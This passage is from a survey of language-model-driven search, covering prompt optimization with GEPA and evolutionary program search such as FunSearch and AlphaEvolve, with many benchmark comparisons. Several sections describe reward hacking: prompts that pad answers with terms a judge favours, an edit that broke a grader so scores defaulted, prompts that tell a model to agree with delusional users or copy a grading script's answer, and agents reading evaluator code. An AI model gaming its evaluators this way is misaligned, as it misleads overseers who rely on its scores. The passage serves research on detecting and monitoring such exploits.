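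| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private data) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 |
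| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 |

GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five of the six tasks, and GRPO scored clearly higher on AIME-2025. Nearly all of GEPA's lead in average score comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, where GRPO barely improved on the starting prompt. Agrawal and colleagues mention that other projects train with up to hundreds of thousands of runs, so GRPO might have matched GEPA with more runs. GEPA's advantage in the number of runs is less doubtful. It used most of its runs to compare candidates, and needed only 79 to 737 runs on the feedback set to reach its best prompts.

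Later work found that the advantage depends on the task. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) compared GEPA with reinforcement learning on three tasks. On two of them, no prompt GEPA found matched the trained model, although training used roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the task model.

Chen asked how much of GEPA's success depends on its more complex steps. In Chen's simpler search, the proposer sees a few random examples of the task and writes a prompt, and the search keeps the best prompt it has found. The proposer doesn't read transcripts or edit parent prompts. With GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, both methods averaged 61.14% over the six tasks, and the simple search used fewer than half as many runs. On individual tasks, GEPA was 6 points ahead on HotpotQA and nearly 5 on LiveBench-Math, while the simple search was 5 ahead on HoVer,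 4 on PUPA and about 2 on IFBench. Each result comes from a single search, and Chen gave the simple search a much larger budget on HoVer after a small one did badly. The differences fit the idea that reading transcripts helps most when a failure could have happened at any of several steps, but Chen points out that the comparison does not isolate the effect of reading transcripts.

Some gains from prompt optimization have little to do with the problem itself. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on 500 mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. The winning prompt told the model to output only the boxed answer, without the prose it used to add after its reasoning. This also made responses about 30% faster, and part of the higher score may be due to answers being easier to grade.

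GEPA's fixed loop may not be the best way to use a capable proposer. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) let an agent decide how to run the search, with the same number of task-model calls as GEPA, and the agent beat GEPA on every prompt task tested. The agent sometimes passed over the highest-scoring prompt because the search history suggested that its score was implausibly high.

### Prompts that exploit their evaluators

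A prompt can also raise its score by producing answers that appeal to the judge model. Wahi ran prompt searches for months on commercial contracts, legal compliance and code quality. In the compliance work, the task model had to decide whether a clause broke a rule, quote the relevant words and explain the decision. The judge model then compared the explanation with one a human reviewer had written.

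The judge put a lot of weight on certain standard terms. The proposer changed the prompt so that every explanation opened with a stock preamble full of those terms, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. According to Wahi, the task model's precision in identifying defects did not change.

That last fact is weaker evidence than it looks, because the explanations could have improved without any change in precision in finding defects. The edit is better evidence, because it added vocabulary but no new analysis. Wahi does not give the number of cases behind either percentage, and none of the suites in the report is the right size to produce both, so the two figures may cover different sets of cases. The size of the jump is therefore uncertain, but the report still shows clearly how such an exploit works.

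Another of Wahi's searches tried to bring a judge's ratings of code, on a scale of 1 to 5, closer to those of human experts. One edit replaced the entire list of grading criteria in the judge's prompt with a placeholder. The judge then gave replies that the scoring code could not read, so the code silently recorded a 3 for everything. Because the experts' ratings were closer to 3 than to the judge's usual 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The search chose this prompt as its winner, and a person discovered the problem later.

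Two 2024 papers had described a simpler form of this, with no archive and no stored prompt. In *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues gave the example of a model that writes Twitter posts to attract attention. It sees how its earlier posts did and makes the next ones more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues had a model revise essays in response to another model's ratings, and the ratings diverged from human judgement. In both cases the model's weights stayed fixed, and the exploit developed in the text the model was reading.

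Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a misleading explanation from one round of revisions may spoil one answer, while a misleading instruction in a stored, shared prompt can spoil a whole class of answers. However, a stored prompt is easier to inspect and undo.

Other optimized prompts are harder to classify. Singhal and colleagues took 148 prompts with checkable requirements, such as a minimum length, and had two optimizers rewrite them. One rewrite changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". Others banned words the original prompt allowed. These changes make a response more likely to pass the check, but they restrict it in ways the user never requested. A judge model flagged such tricks in 86% of the prompts from TextGrad, an older optimizer, and 37% of those from the researchers' own method. It also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts,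 so the difference between the methods is more informative than either figure alone. Demanding 65 sentences when the user wants at least 50 could also be seen as a sensible safety margin.

GEPA can also put details of the test into the prompt. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), it improved the prompt of an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 195 and gained lessons that named individual tasks and gave exact file paths. For a statistics task, the prompt listed phrases that the evaluator looks for in the program's output, such as "SAMPLING FOR MODEL". The statistics software prints that phrase when it runs, so the lesson may only help an agent that does the analysis to pass, but an agent could also print the phrase without doing the analysis.

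### Whether an optimized prompt states its exploit

*Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, a post about Biddulph and Carroll's experiments, suggests that any strategy GEPA learns must appear in the prompt. If cheating earns a higher score, the proposer has to tell the task model to cheat.

Biddulph and Carroll tested this on their three tasks, each of which had a deliberate flaw in its evaluator.

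- In a multiple-choice quiz, half the questions came with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and the evaluator rewarded the hinted answer.
- In a chat task, users asked whether a delusional idea was true. The evaluator rewarded agreement, but only with users whose past conversations showed that they trusted AI.
- In a word puzzle, the task model had to link two words through common phrases and criticize its own links. The criticism made the judge stricter, so it paid to leave it out.

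They ran GEPA on each task and also trained the same task model with reinforcement learning. Another model then checked for a clear statement of the exploit, either in GEPA's prompt or in the reasoning that the trained model wrote before answering. When the exploit was frequent, such statements appeared more consistently in the prompts than in the reasoning. The prompts tended to describe the exploit in detail, while the trained models mentioned it in passing or not at all. Because the prompts were explicit, the researchers could also reduce the cheating by having a model delete the lines about the exploit.

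The experiment favours prompts in some ways. The exploits were simple enough for a trained model to carry out without any written reasoning, so it didn't have to mention them. Biddulph and Carroll don't expect prompts to have this advantage when exploits are complicated, as in programming tasks. They used only one task model. In most of the GEPA runs, they also told the proposers to look for exploits because these models seemed reluctant to suggest any. Prompts from runs without that instruction still seemed easier to monitor than the trained models' reasoning.

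A few prompts produced the exploit without describing it. One described the task model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", and the model copied the script's answer more often. Another instructed it to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID", which led it to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Most of these prompts were what remained after a model had deleted the explicit instructions. But in an early version of the word puzzle, GEPA itself sometimes produced two rules that were hard to satisfy together: never use a weak link, and always make the chain three words long. The task model would then use a weak link without disclosing it.

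The intuition also fails when the task model already cheats. In that early puzzle, the model rarely criticized itself whatever the prompt said, so an instruction about self-criticism would have made little difference. A clean prompt therefore shows only that the search did not need to include an instruction for the exploit.

Long prompts are also hard to interpret, because a reader cannot easily tell which instructions matter. Chen reports that GEPA's prompts for HotpotQA ran to 10,479 characters, compared with 3,009 for the simpler search. Biddulph and Carroll had a model try removing different pieces of their prompts. In all three tasks, they could cut the prompts to less than half their length and keep at least 95% of the score, and the shorter prompts stated the exploit just as often.

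### Readable text with unexpected effects

Someone who understands every sentence of a prompt may still be wrong about what it will do. The effect of an added line depends on how the task model combines it with the rest of the prompt, the user's message and what the model learned in training.

Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for additions that made the task model fail while leaving the instructions complete and correct. The resulting prompt mentioned that honey never spoils, that the Nile is the longest river, and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. This trivia reduced GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended with the words "<final answer>", copied from the formatting instruction, instead of a number. A reader would probably find the trivia odd but would be unlikely to predict that mistake. Because the search selected for harmful additions,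 the result does not show how often an ordinary edit goes this wrong.

But ordinary edits do go wrong. In Wahi's system, a model reviewed each proposed edit before the outer loop tried it, yet one edit that got through cut the pass rate on a set of examples from 88.9% to 33.3%.

A task model may also fail to follow an exploit that its prompt states explicitly. One version of Biddulph and Carroll's quiz rewarded the task model for repeating an earlier wrong answer, and GEPA wrote prompts instructing it to do so. But the user asked the model not to "anchor" on the previous response, and the model did not consistently follow the prompt over the user. Deleting that line from the user's message raised the average score under one such prompt from 0.69 to 0.87.

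A prompt's effects are partly predictable. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points, so much of their advice must have affected both models in the same way. But a prompt that works as intended may still change behaviour that nobody is measuring. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's Elo rating at noughts and crosses. Over 200 games against one fixed opponent, the number of different games the model played fell from 96 to six with the new prompt.

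## What the language model's planning adds

To test whether FunSearch needed a language model, its developers replaced the model with a routine that edits programs at random and left the rest of the system in place. According to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, the FunSearch paper, each mutation adds a new variable at a random point in the program and sets it to the result of a random operation, such as a product or a logarithm. It may also delete existing operations, or change them or their inputs.

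Take a short priority function that adds up the digits of a point `v` and returns the remainder after division by three:

```
def priority(v):
    a = np.sum(v)
    return a % 3
```

A random mutation might add a line:

```
def priority(v):
    a = np.sum(v)
    b = a * -7
    return a % 3
```

The new line does nothing, because no other line uses `b`. A language model might make this edit instead:

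```
def priority(v):
    a = np.sum(v)
    b = np.sum(v == v[::-1])
    return a % 3 + b
```

Now `b` counts the positions at which the digits match their mirror image, and the last line gives symmetric points a higher priority. The edit may not raise the score, but it tests an idea about symmetry, and its two changes only work together. The random routine could not have made this edit, because its operations do not include comparing two values.

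FunSearch's developers tuned the random mutation routine so that it could, in principle, reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs, but they kept finding operations they had left out. They then compared it with the language model on admissible sets, the building blocks of FunSearch's bound on the growth of cap sets. With Codey, a Google model for writing code, two of five runs found a complete set of 3,003 elements within 2.5 million programs. The random runs levelled off at least 240 elements short, after more than 50 million programs. Random mutation still did better than the developers expected, which they attributed to the fixed code around the function and to the outer loop.

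### What the model can use

A language model brings general knowledge from its training. In the image-classifier example from the AlphaEvolve paper, the model switches the training algorithm from Adam to AdamW because AdamW is "generally a better choice". The model can also follow the parent program's logic and compare it with other programs and their scores. When Novikov and colleagues left background on the problem out of AlphaEvolve's prompts, results got worse on both matrix multiplication and kissing numbers.

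A useful hint can be very short. Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve look for small Nikodym sets in a finite plane of q² points. For every point in the plane, a Nikodym set must contain all the other points on some line through that point. Without a hint, the best sets left out on the order of q log q points. The team ran the search again and told the model that a set could leave out about q^1.5 points, which is far more when q is large. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number and eventually reached the full number.

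The hint gave a target but no method. It may have steered the model away from an approach that could never reach that target, or pointed it to a published construction in its training data. Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem wrote the prompt. It used the advice as fully as it could while keeping to the general idea.

Error messages and the result of each test help a language model repair its programs. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write programs for AtCoder contest problems. When a program failed some of its tests, the next version fixed it completely 52% of the time with this feedback and 36% of the time without it. Final scores did not clearly differ, perhaps because later attempts made up for the failed repairs.

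Feedback helps later calls only if the proposer puts what it learned into the candidate. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, optimized a prompt for sorting bank customers' questions into 12 categories. The category names appeared only in the error feedback. The search reached 37% accuracy on held-out questions. The researchers then added one sentence telling the proposer to copy facts from the feedback into the prompt, and accuracy rose to 86%. On another task, where the starting prompt already listed the possible answers, the same sentence lowered accuracy by six points.

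Yang and Shi also tried showing the proposer a summary of every failure instead of the first four. The summary put the search ahead by 17 points in the second round, but this advantage was gone by the fourth round. As the prompt improved, the early failures disappeared from the list and new ones took their place, so showing four at a time was enough.

Some proposers can also read the evaluator. In Vesper, the coding agent works in a copy of a repository that includes the scoring code, and can open files and run evaluations before submitting anything. The agent can therefore see exactly what counts as a good solution and what the evaluator fails to check.

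### Several changes in one edit

A search that makes one small change at a time gets stuck when changes help only in combination, as random mutation did on Lehman and colleagues' repair task. *OpenJarvis* (2026) describes how a language model can avoid this when configuring a personal AI assistant. In a single proposal, the model can rewrite a tool's description, change the prompt, switch to another engine and adjust the text-generation settings. The model can still get stuck if it doesn't think of a useful combination, but its proposals beat an evolutionary search over the same parts of the assistant. They did worse when the model could change fewer parts.

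AlphaEvolve's prompt instructs the model to make consistent changes. If an edit refers to a new setting, for example, the model should also propose a change that adds the setting. In the matrix multiplication search, the evolved program uses a new weight-decay setting in its optimizer and defines the range of values to try about 200 lines further down. Either change alone would have been useless or would probably have crashed the program.

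That program took 15 rounds of edits. The model planned groups of related changes rather than the whole program at once, and the archive accumulated the ones that scored well.

### When a stronger model helps

Novikov and colleagues write that FunSearch used small models and got no benefit from larger ones, while AlphaEvolve does better as its models improve. A likely reason is that FunSearch showed the model only earlier programs and asked for one short function, so a stronger model had little extra to work with. The FunSearch supplement does report that Codey did better than StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, finding two complete admissible sets in five runs while StarCoder found none. Five runs each are too few to draw a firm conclusion, and StarCoder's sets were still large enough to beat the previous bound on cap sets.

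Novikov and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication search with a single small model instead of the usual mixture of small and large models, and the results were clearly worse. The test reduced the variety of models as well as their ability, so it can't separate the two effects.

Georgiev and colleagues compared a cheap model with one that cost about 15 times as much per unit of text read and 30 times as much per unit written. On an autocorrelation inequality, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls to beat the published bound, but it still did so for much less money, a few dollars in total. The saving shrinks when evaluation is slow, because each call produces another program to evaluate. The gap in calls tended to be larger on harder problems, and on Nikodym sets the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

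Even so, runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used cheap ones. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that a weaker model's ideas are usually worse but may be very different, which adds variety to the search.

Yang and Shi replaced GPT-4.1 mini with the larger GPT-4.1 as the proposer on three prompt tasks and found no clear gain. In those tasks, the feedback already contained most of what the prompt was missing, so the proposer mainly had to write it down. A stronger model probably helps more when it has to work out something it wasn't given, as with the Nikodym sets.

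### More reasoning or more candidates

With a fixed token limit, a search can produce many candidates quickly or spend longer on each one. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) compared the two approaches on the circle-packing puzzle. The paper's system, Vesper, used a coding agent, while OpenEvolve made a single model call for each candidate. Each run was limited to 40 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

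| System and model | Candidates per run | Tokens per candidate | Best sum of radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vesper, GPT-5.2-Codex | 452 | 89,600 | 2.63599 |
| OpenEvolve, GPT-5.2-Codex | 1,510 | 26,500 | 2.54142 |
| Vesper, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 110 | 369,600 | 2.63586 |
| OpenEvolve, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 1,487 | 26,900 | 2.48092 |

Vesper won with both models while producing far fewer candidates. Its tokens cost more on average, so the researchers also ran OpenEvolve with GPT-5.2 until it had spent as much money as Vesper. OpenEvolve produced 4,239 candidates, and its best result was 2.502.

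Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that it is better to spend the budget on thinking more deeply about each candidate than on generating more candidates. The result is large, but it comes from one puzzle, with two runs for each setup. It also does not isolate the effect of thinking, because an agent that runs its code and fixes the errors is already trying things out and keeping what works. Some of Vesper's advantage may therefore come from selection inside each session. A cleaner test would use the same agent throughout and vary only how long it could reason.

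### Small refinements and larger jumps

*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 models in the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks, including route planning, prompt writing and finding equations that fit data. A model's ability to solve a task without search explained part of its final result, but how often its edits improved on the candidates it started from explained considerably more. The best runs made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated on similar candidates, while weaker models kept jumping to very different ones without building on what worked. Novelty alone did not predict success, and helped only when the search was already concentrated around good candidates.

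To test this directly, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of a good refiner's proposals with those of a model that performed similarly without search but refined less reliably. The more they replaced, the worse the search did on route planning and on packing items into bins. The effect was weaker on prompts.

This seems to conflict with what Georgiev and colleagues found when they mixed in cheap models. The archives may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues' loop kept only the highest scorers, so an unusual but mediocre candidate soon disappeared, whereas AlphaEvolve's islands and grid could preserve it for later candidates to build on. The 15 models were also old by 2026 standards, with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the strongest.

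Many edits are very small. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four systems and had a language model classify every edit. The most common kind adjusted numbers in existing code. Edits that changed the program's structure were rarer but more likely to raise the score.

The researchers then took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and let a standard numerical optimizer adjust their constants, with 24 evaluations for each program. In 13 of the 15 cases they compared, the tuned program scored at least as well as the run's final best. The later model calls in those runs had therefore achieved little that numerical tuning could not. The model's planning seems to matter most for a program's structure, which a numerical optimizer can't change.

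Pelleriti and colleagues also took 36 prompts that had led to record scores and gave each one to a model ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically reached 76% of the original score. The researchers infer that the prompt largely determines the gain, but not the program. That inference is too strong, because a new record often improves only slightly on the last one, so a program with 76% of the record score may well be worse than its own parent.

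Without selection, a language model's edits can also explore far fewer kinds of program than random mutation does. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky asked models to mutate a program 300 successive times and accepted every valid result, with no scoring. The programs, written in a very simple language, controlled an agent on a grid. Random mutation visited about 143 different program structures in each series. A typical series of edits by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite visited about ten, and many series ended up alternating between two programs.

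The wording of the prompt strongly affected variety. Asking for "exploratory modifications" produced an average of 140 structures, close to the result of random mutation, while asking for "a small mutation" produced fewer than two. Models with reasoning turned on also produced more variety, though the researchers tested each model only once per prompt. Because the models had no goal to plan for, the experiment shows their default tendencies rather than their ability to plan. Those tendencies would still affect an outer loop that relied on the proposer alone for variety.

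### Recall that looks like planning

A good proposal may come from memory. *LLM-ACES* (2026) tested a model on finding well-known physics equations from sets of measurements. The model got very close within a few rounds and recovered 31 of 120 equations exactly. Such quick success suggests that the model recognized many of them, although a good search would also recover known equations. To make recognition harder, the researchers prepared versions of other benchmarks without the original variable names or any mention of the subject.

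In materials science, recall can be easier to spot. According to *LLEMA* (2025), when researchers simply asked a model for new insulating materials of a certain type, almost all its suggestions were already in a public database. Showing the model its earlier attempts reduced this repetition only a little, and an archive with several islands reduced it further.

For new mathematics, it can be difficult to tell whether the model found a construction or recalled it. AlphaEvolve's best Kakeya set in four dimensions was almost the same as a published one, differing only in a smaller part of the space. Georgiev and colleagues had not given the system that paper, and they regard the result as a great example of it finding deep structure. However, the paper could have been in the model's training data. A record cannot come from recall alone, because it has not been published before, but the model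 may recall most of the construction and add only the last improvement.

### No lasting aim

In the standard loop, the model plans one edit per call. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) notes that the search builds each new prompt from the archive and keeps nothing else between calls. A model could plan to restructure a program now and make it faster in the next step, but the next call may start from a different parent and will not include that plan. Repeating the same instructions and keeping high scorers in the archive can move hundreds of candidates in a steady direction, so such a direction does not show that the model was pursuing a long-term aim.

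Parts of a plan can remain in the code. The matrix multiplication program contains comments that explain its edits, and the language model can read them in a later call. One comment recommends a smaller starting scale, and the comment on the next line recommends increasing it slightly.

Lost plans may also explain some wasted work. In Pelleriti and colleagues' runs, about 30% of the lines that models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier from the same program's ancestors. The models typically added a line back five rounds after deleting it. The share of these copies grew during nearly every run.

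Some systems give the proposer a memory, so a plan can last for much of the run. *SeaEvo* (2026) has the model diagnose the parent's weaknesses and describe a strategy before it writes code, then makes the strategy available to later calls. In *LabBook* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a single agent updates its notes with each new program and uses them to look up past experiments. On 49 computer science problems, it gave better results for its cost than the evolutionary systems the researchers compared it with. In Farahbakhsh and colleagues' AgentDiscover, the agent that proposes candidates also directs the search and can look up every past attempt.

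Giving the language model more history does not always help. Vesper's agents did no better when they could search the record of past trials, and reading it used up tokens. Xu and colleagues found that older programs took up almost half of each prompt in their version of ShinkaEvolve. Their version could test only 27 programs per problem, compared with 54 for a simpler search that repeatedly wrote a program from scratch and revised it a few times. The simpler search also scored higher, although the systems differed in other ways.

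Advice based on earlier attempts can also be wrong. One task in *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) was to send data over a network at low cost. A model reviewed the earlier attempts and recommended reusing the same connections to save money. This caused congestion, which slowed the transfers and lowered the scores.

### A better solution or a higher score

When prompted for a higher score, the model can plan for one in two ways. In the sorting example, it might use its knowledge of sorting to predict that a different algorithm would be faster, or its knowledge of the evaluator to predict that an empty list will pass.

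A language model can plan around the evaluator without exploiting it. In the matrix multiplication search, the evaluator rounded coefficients to whole numbers and halves. The prompt asked for coefficients close to those values, and the model added a penalty for any that were far from them. This raised the score by serving the intended task of finding an exact method.

Not every exploit is planned. A model may plan a real improvement but make a mistake in the code, and the program may get a high score because the evaluator doesn't detect the mistake. The model's written reasons would not reveal the exploit, because they would describe the planned improvement.

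A more capable proposer is better at both kinds of planning. In Ishibashi and colleagues' circle-packing runs, a second agent checked the candidates for exploits. It flagged 8% to 17% of GPT-5.2-Codex's candidates and none of the smaller model's.

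## What selection adds, compared with independent sampling

A language model can confidently propose a program that doesn't work. The outer loop runs each program, so a broken one gets a bad score and is dropped. Novikov and colleagues write that this check lets AlphaEvolve run for many steps, because it largely filters out the model's false claims.

Independent sampling is also a simple form of selection, and it has the same protection. But it has no archive for later candidates to start from. An archive can hold several different starting points in case one of them leads to no improvement.

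An archive helps most when a good solution takes many steps. Suppose a program needs 15 separate improvements, and the model has a one-in-ten chance of finding the next one on each attempt. A search that keeps each improvement in an archive needs about 150 attempts. If the model had to find all 15 in the same attempt, with the same chance for each, it would need about 10^15 attempts. Real models starting from scratch need far fewer, because they learned many standard improvements in training and can put them all in the first program they write, so the archive is useful for the improvements that remain.

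### Removing evolution from FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch's developers tested the archive by giving the model the same initial prompt every time and keeping the best program it wrote. They used the admissible-set problem from the random-mutation test and compared the versions at equal numbers of programs. According to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, the version without evolution never found the complete set in five runs, while the full system found it twice. That difference could be luck, but the version without evolution also found smaller sets on average. Of the changes the developers tried, only removing evolution and removing the fixed code around the priority function made the results much worse.

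Smaller changes to the archive had less effect. With a single island, FunSearch found large sets but never the complete one. With one earlier program in the prompt instead of two, it found the complete set in one run of five. Five runs are too few to tell how much the extra islands or the second program matters.

FunSearch also depended on many independent runs. Only 4 of 140 runs on the cap set problem in dimension 8 found a set of the record size, 512, so the developers were in effect sampling whole runs and keeping the best.

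Novikov and colleagues did a similar test on AlphaEvolve, repeatedly giving the model the same initial program. Averaged over three runs, results were clearly worse than with the full system on both matrix multiplication and kissing numbers. They compared the two versions at equal fractions of a "compute budget", but did not explain in the comparison what the budget counts.

Comparing evolution with independent sampling by the number of programs generated can favor evolution, because its prompts include earlier programs and are therefore longer. FunSearch's prompts held only two short functions, so counting programs probably gave evolution a modest advantage. AlphaEvolve's prompts can hold several long programs, so counting programs could be quite misleading there.

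### Why an evolutionary candidate costs more

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured the difference. They compared OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, all with GPT-5 mini as the proposer, on five tasks:

- packing circles into a square
- the Heilbronn triangle problem, which is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible
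- PRISM, scheduling work on servers that run language models
- Cloudcast, sending data to many destinations at low cost
- transaction scheduling, ordering transactions so that they finish as early as possible

Each system ran 40 times on each task, for a total of 600 runs. Each run produced 200 candidates, giving 8,000 for each pair of system and task. For comparison, the researchers drew 8,000 independent samples for each task, using only the task description.

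An evolutionary candidate used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the system and task, while an independent sample used between 4,000 and 6,000. On average, one candidate used about as many tokens as six samples, mainly because the proposer takes as input the parent and part of the archive, both of which grow during the run. Retries and the extra calls that some systems make to steer the search also add tokens, and they bring the average to between 1.3 and 1.8 model calls per candidate.

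Evolution uses more tokens than independent sampling, but little of the increase is additional reasoning. In OpenEvolve, reasoning made up about 8% of the tokens, or roughly 1,800 per candidate, compared with 1,000 to 2,800 per independent sample. Most of the extra tokens give the model information about earlier attempts.

Counting candidates can also distort comparisons between evolutionary systems. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve used 1.9 times as many tokens per candidate as OpenEvolve.

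### The comparison at equal tokens

Oved and colleagues replayed the logs of all 600 runs and compared the best scores at equal numbers of tokens. This gave independent sampling about six times as many attempts as evolution. They also removed exploits, one of which had raised AdaEvolve's score on transaction scheduling to five times that of sampling.

The table gives evolution's best score divided by sampling's, so 1.00 is a tie. Ranges cover the three evolutionary systems.

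| Task | Cost of a candidate, in samples | Ratio at equal candidates | Ratio at equal tokens | Sampling's gain from its last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle | 6.0 | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 | 1.37% |
| Cloudcast | 5.8 | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 | 3.63% |
| Circle packing | 4.6 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 | 0.00% |
| Transaction scheduling | 7.2 | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 | 0.44% |
| PRISM | 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38% |

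With the same number of tokens, evolution did 23% to 28% better on the three Heilbronn pairs. On the other 12, it led by 5% or less, except for OpenEvolve on Cloudcast, where it was very slightly behind.

Oved and colleagues conclude that the advantage claimed for evolutionary systems often comes from how the search budget is counted. Their own figures suggest that the counting matters less than they conclude. With the exploits removed and the number of candidates equal, evolution led by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 pairs. Matching tokens instead raised that to 12 pairs and lowered the average ratio from 1.09 to 1.07. It also gave sampling six times as many attempts, but these hardly helped because sampling had nearly levelled off on most tasks.

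A lead of a few percent can also matter. In 2025, AlphaEvolve raised the record for the sum of the radii in a packing of 26 circles from 2.634 to 2.6358, a gain of less than 0.1%. A packing that scores 4% lower has a sum of about 2.53, far below even the previous record.

The margins could be too low or too high. The comparison stops where the independent samples ran out, about a fifth of the way through evolution's logged tokens. Evolution's scores were still rising, so the researchers regard its margins as lower bounds. This is least certain on Cloudcast, where the last doubling of independent samples still raised the score by 3.63%, nearly as much as evolution's largest lead there.

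At each budget, the researchers divided evolution's tokens among whatever number of runs worked best, which favours evolution because a user could not know that number in advance. But they also counted every token equally, while providers usually charge less for text that a model reads than for text it writes. Many of evolution's extra tokens are read rather than written, so a comparison in which each method spent the same amount of money would probably favour evolution more.

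The choice of model made a larger difference. Evolution can help very little on a task with one model and a great deal with another. Oved and colleagues repeated the two mathematical tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and got similar results, with leads of 17% to 26% on Heilbronn and 1% to 7% on circle packing. But when they repeated the other three tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution led by 53% to 59% on Cloudcast, 15% to 25% on transaction scheduling and 6% to 15% on PRISM. Perhaps Gemini 2.5 Flash was less likely to write a good program from scratch, which left more for later edits to improve.

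### Keeping only the best program

Where evolution does beat sampling, it may not need such an elaborate archive. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) reduced the archive to a single program. In each round, their method, hill sampling, asks the model for a batch of separate edits to the best program so far, for example 512. The best edited program replaces the current one if it scores at least as well. There are no islands or grids, and the prompt contains no other programs.

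The researchers compared this with repeated sampling, in which the model always edits the original program, and gave both methods the same number of model calls. Matching the number of calls is fairer here than in Oved and colleagues' comparison because both methods' prompts contain one program, although the best program may grow longer as it improves.

Only versions of hill sampling reached the top score on circle packing. The best run with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, reached 2.63598, slightly above AlphaEvolve's 2025 result, after 14 rounds and less than five hours on eight GPUs. Hill sampling also beat AlphaEvolve's result on Erdős's minimum overlap problem, which concerns how little a function and its complement can overlap when one slides past the other. Repeated sampling did well on average on this problem, but none of its runs matched hill sampling's best.

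On a third problem, about sums and differences of sets of whole numbers, the methods did not differ significantly, and all of them stopped at about 95% of AlphaEvolve's score. The starting program searched only numbers below 250, but the best known sets contain far larger ones, possibly in the millions. The researchers later removed the starting program, told the model roughly how large the sets should be, and switched to gpt-oss-20b, and that run reached 99%. The new model may explain part of the gain, but a poor starting program can evidently limit every method that edits it.

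Beck and colleagues then restored several of the missing features and tested them on the minimum overlap problem. They tried keeping several top programs, adding random or dissimilar ones, evolving separate populations, and showing the model the output of its code. None gave a significant improvement, and all lowered the average result. The evidence is limited because the researchers used a different model for each of the three problems and only three runs per method in the main comparison.

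Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested the same question more widely in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*. They compared 30 search strategies using four models on three problems, and generated more than 3.1 million candidates in total. The simple baseline in their comparison is almost the same as hill sampling, since it always edits the best program so far.

Choosing parents from a larger group of top programs never significantly beat the baseline. The most promising strategy edited the best program 80% of the time and a random earlier one 20% of the time. Gupta and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of baseline runs and compared each strategy with them on all 12 combinations of model and problem. The 80/20 strategy won on most combinations in 91% of these comparisons, while OpenEvolve's full recipe did so in only 3%. The 91% was not statistically significant once the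 researchers corrected for the number of strategies, since one of so many was likely to do well by chance.

Variety may help on the Heilbronn problem. Both gpt-oss models got better results there when they sometimes edited a random earlier program, and strategies that spread their attempts over a tree of earlier programs also did particularly well. Oved and colleagues found the largest advantage for evolution on this same problem. However, every strategy in Gupta and colleagues' study edited earlier programs, so we can't tell from it whether evolution beats independent sampling.

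### Many short runs or a few long ones

An evolutionary search can also restart from scratch several times and keep the best run. This combines evolution within each run with independent sampling between runs. In an earlier paper, *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) used the same three systems and five tasks to study how long each run should be.

The best way to divide a fixed number of candidates into runs varied widely. With about 800 candidates in total on PRISM, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 candidates each, and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. Runs that short leave little time for improvements to accumulate, so OpenEvolve's best setting was fairly close to independent sampling.

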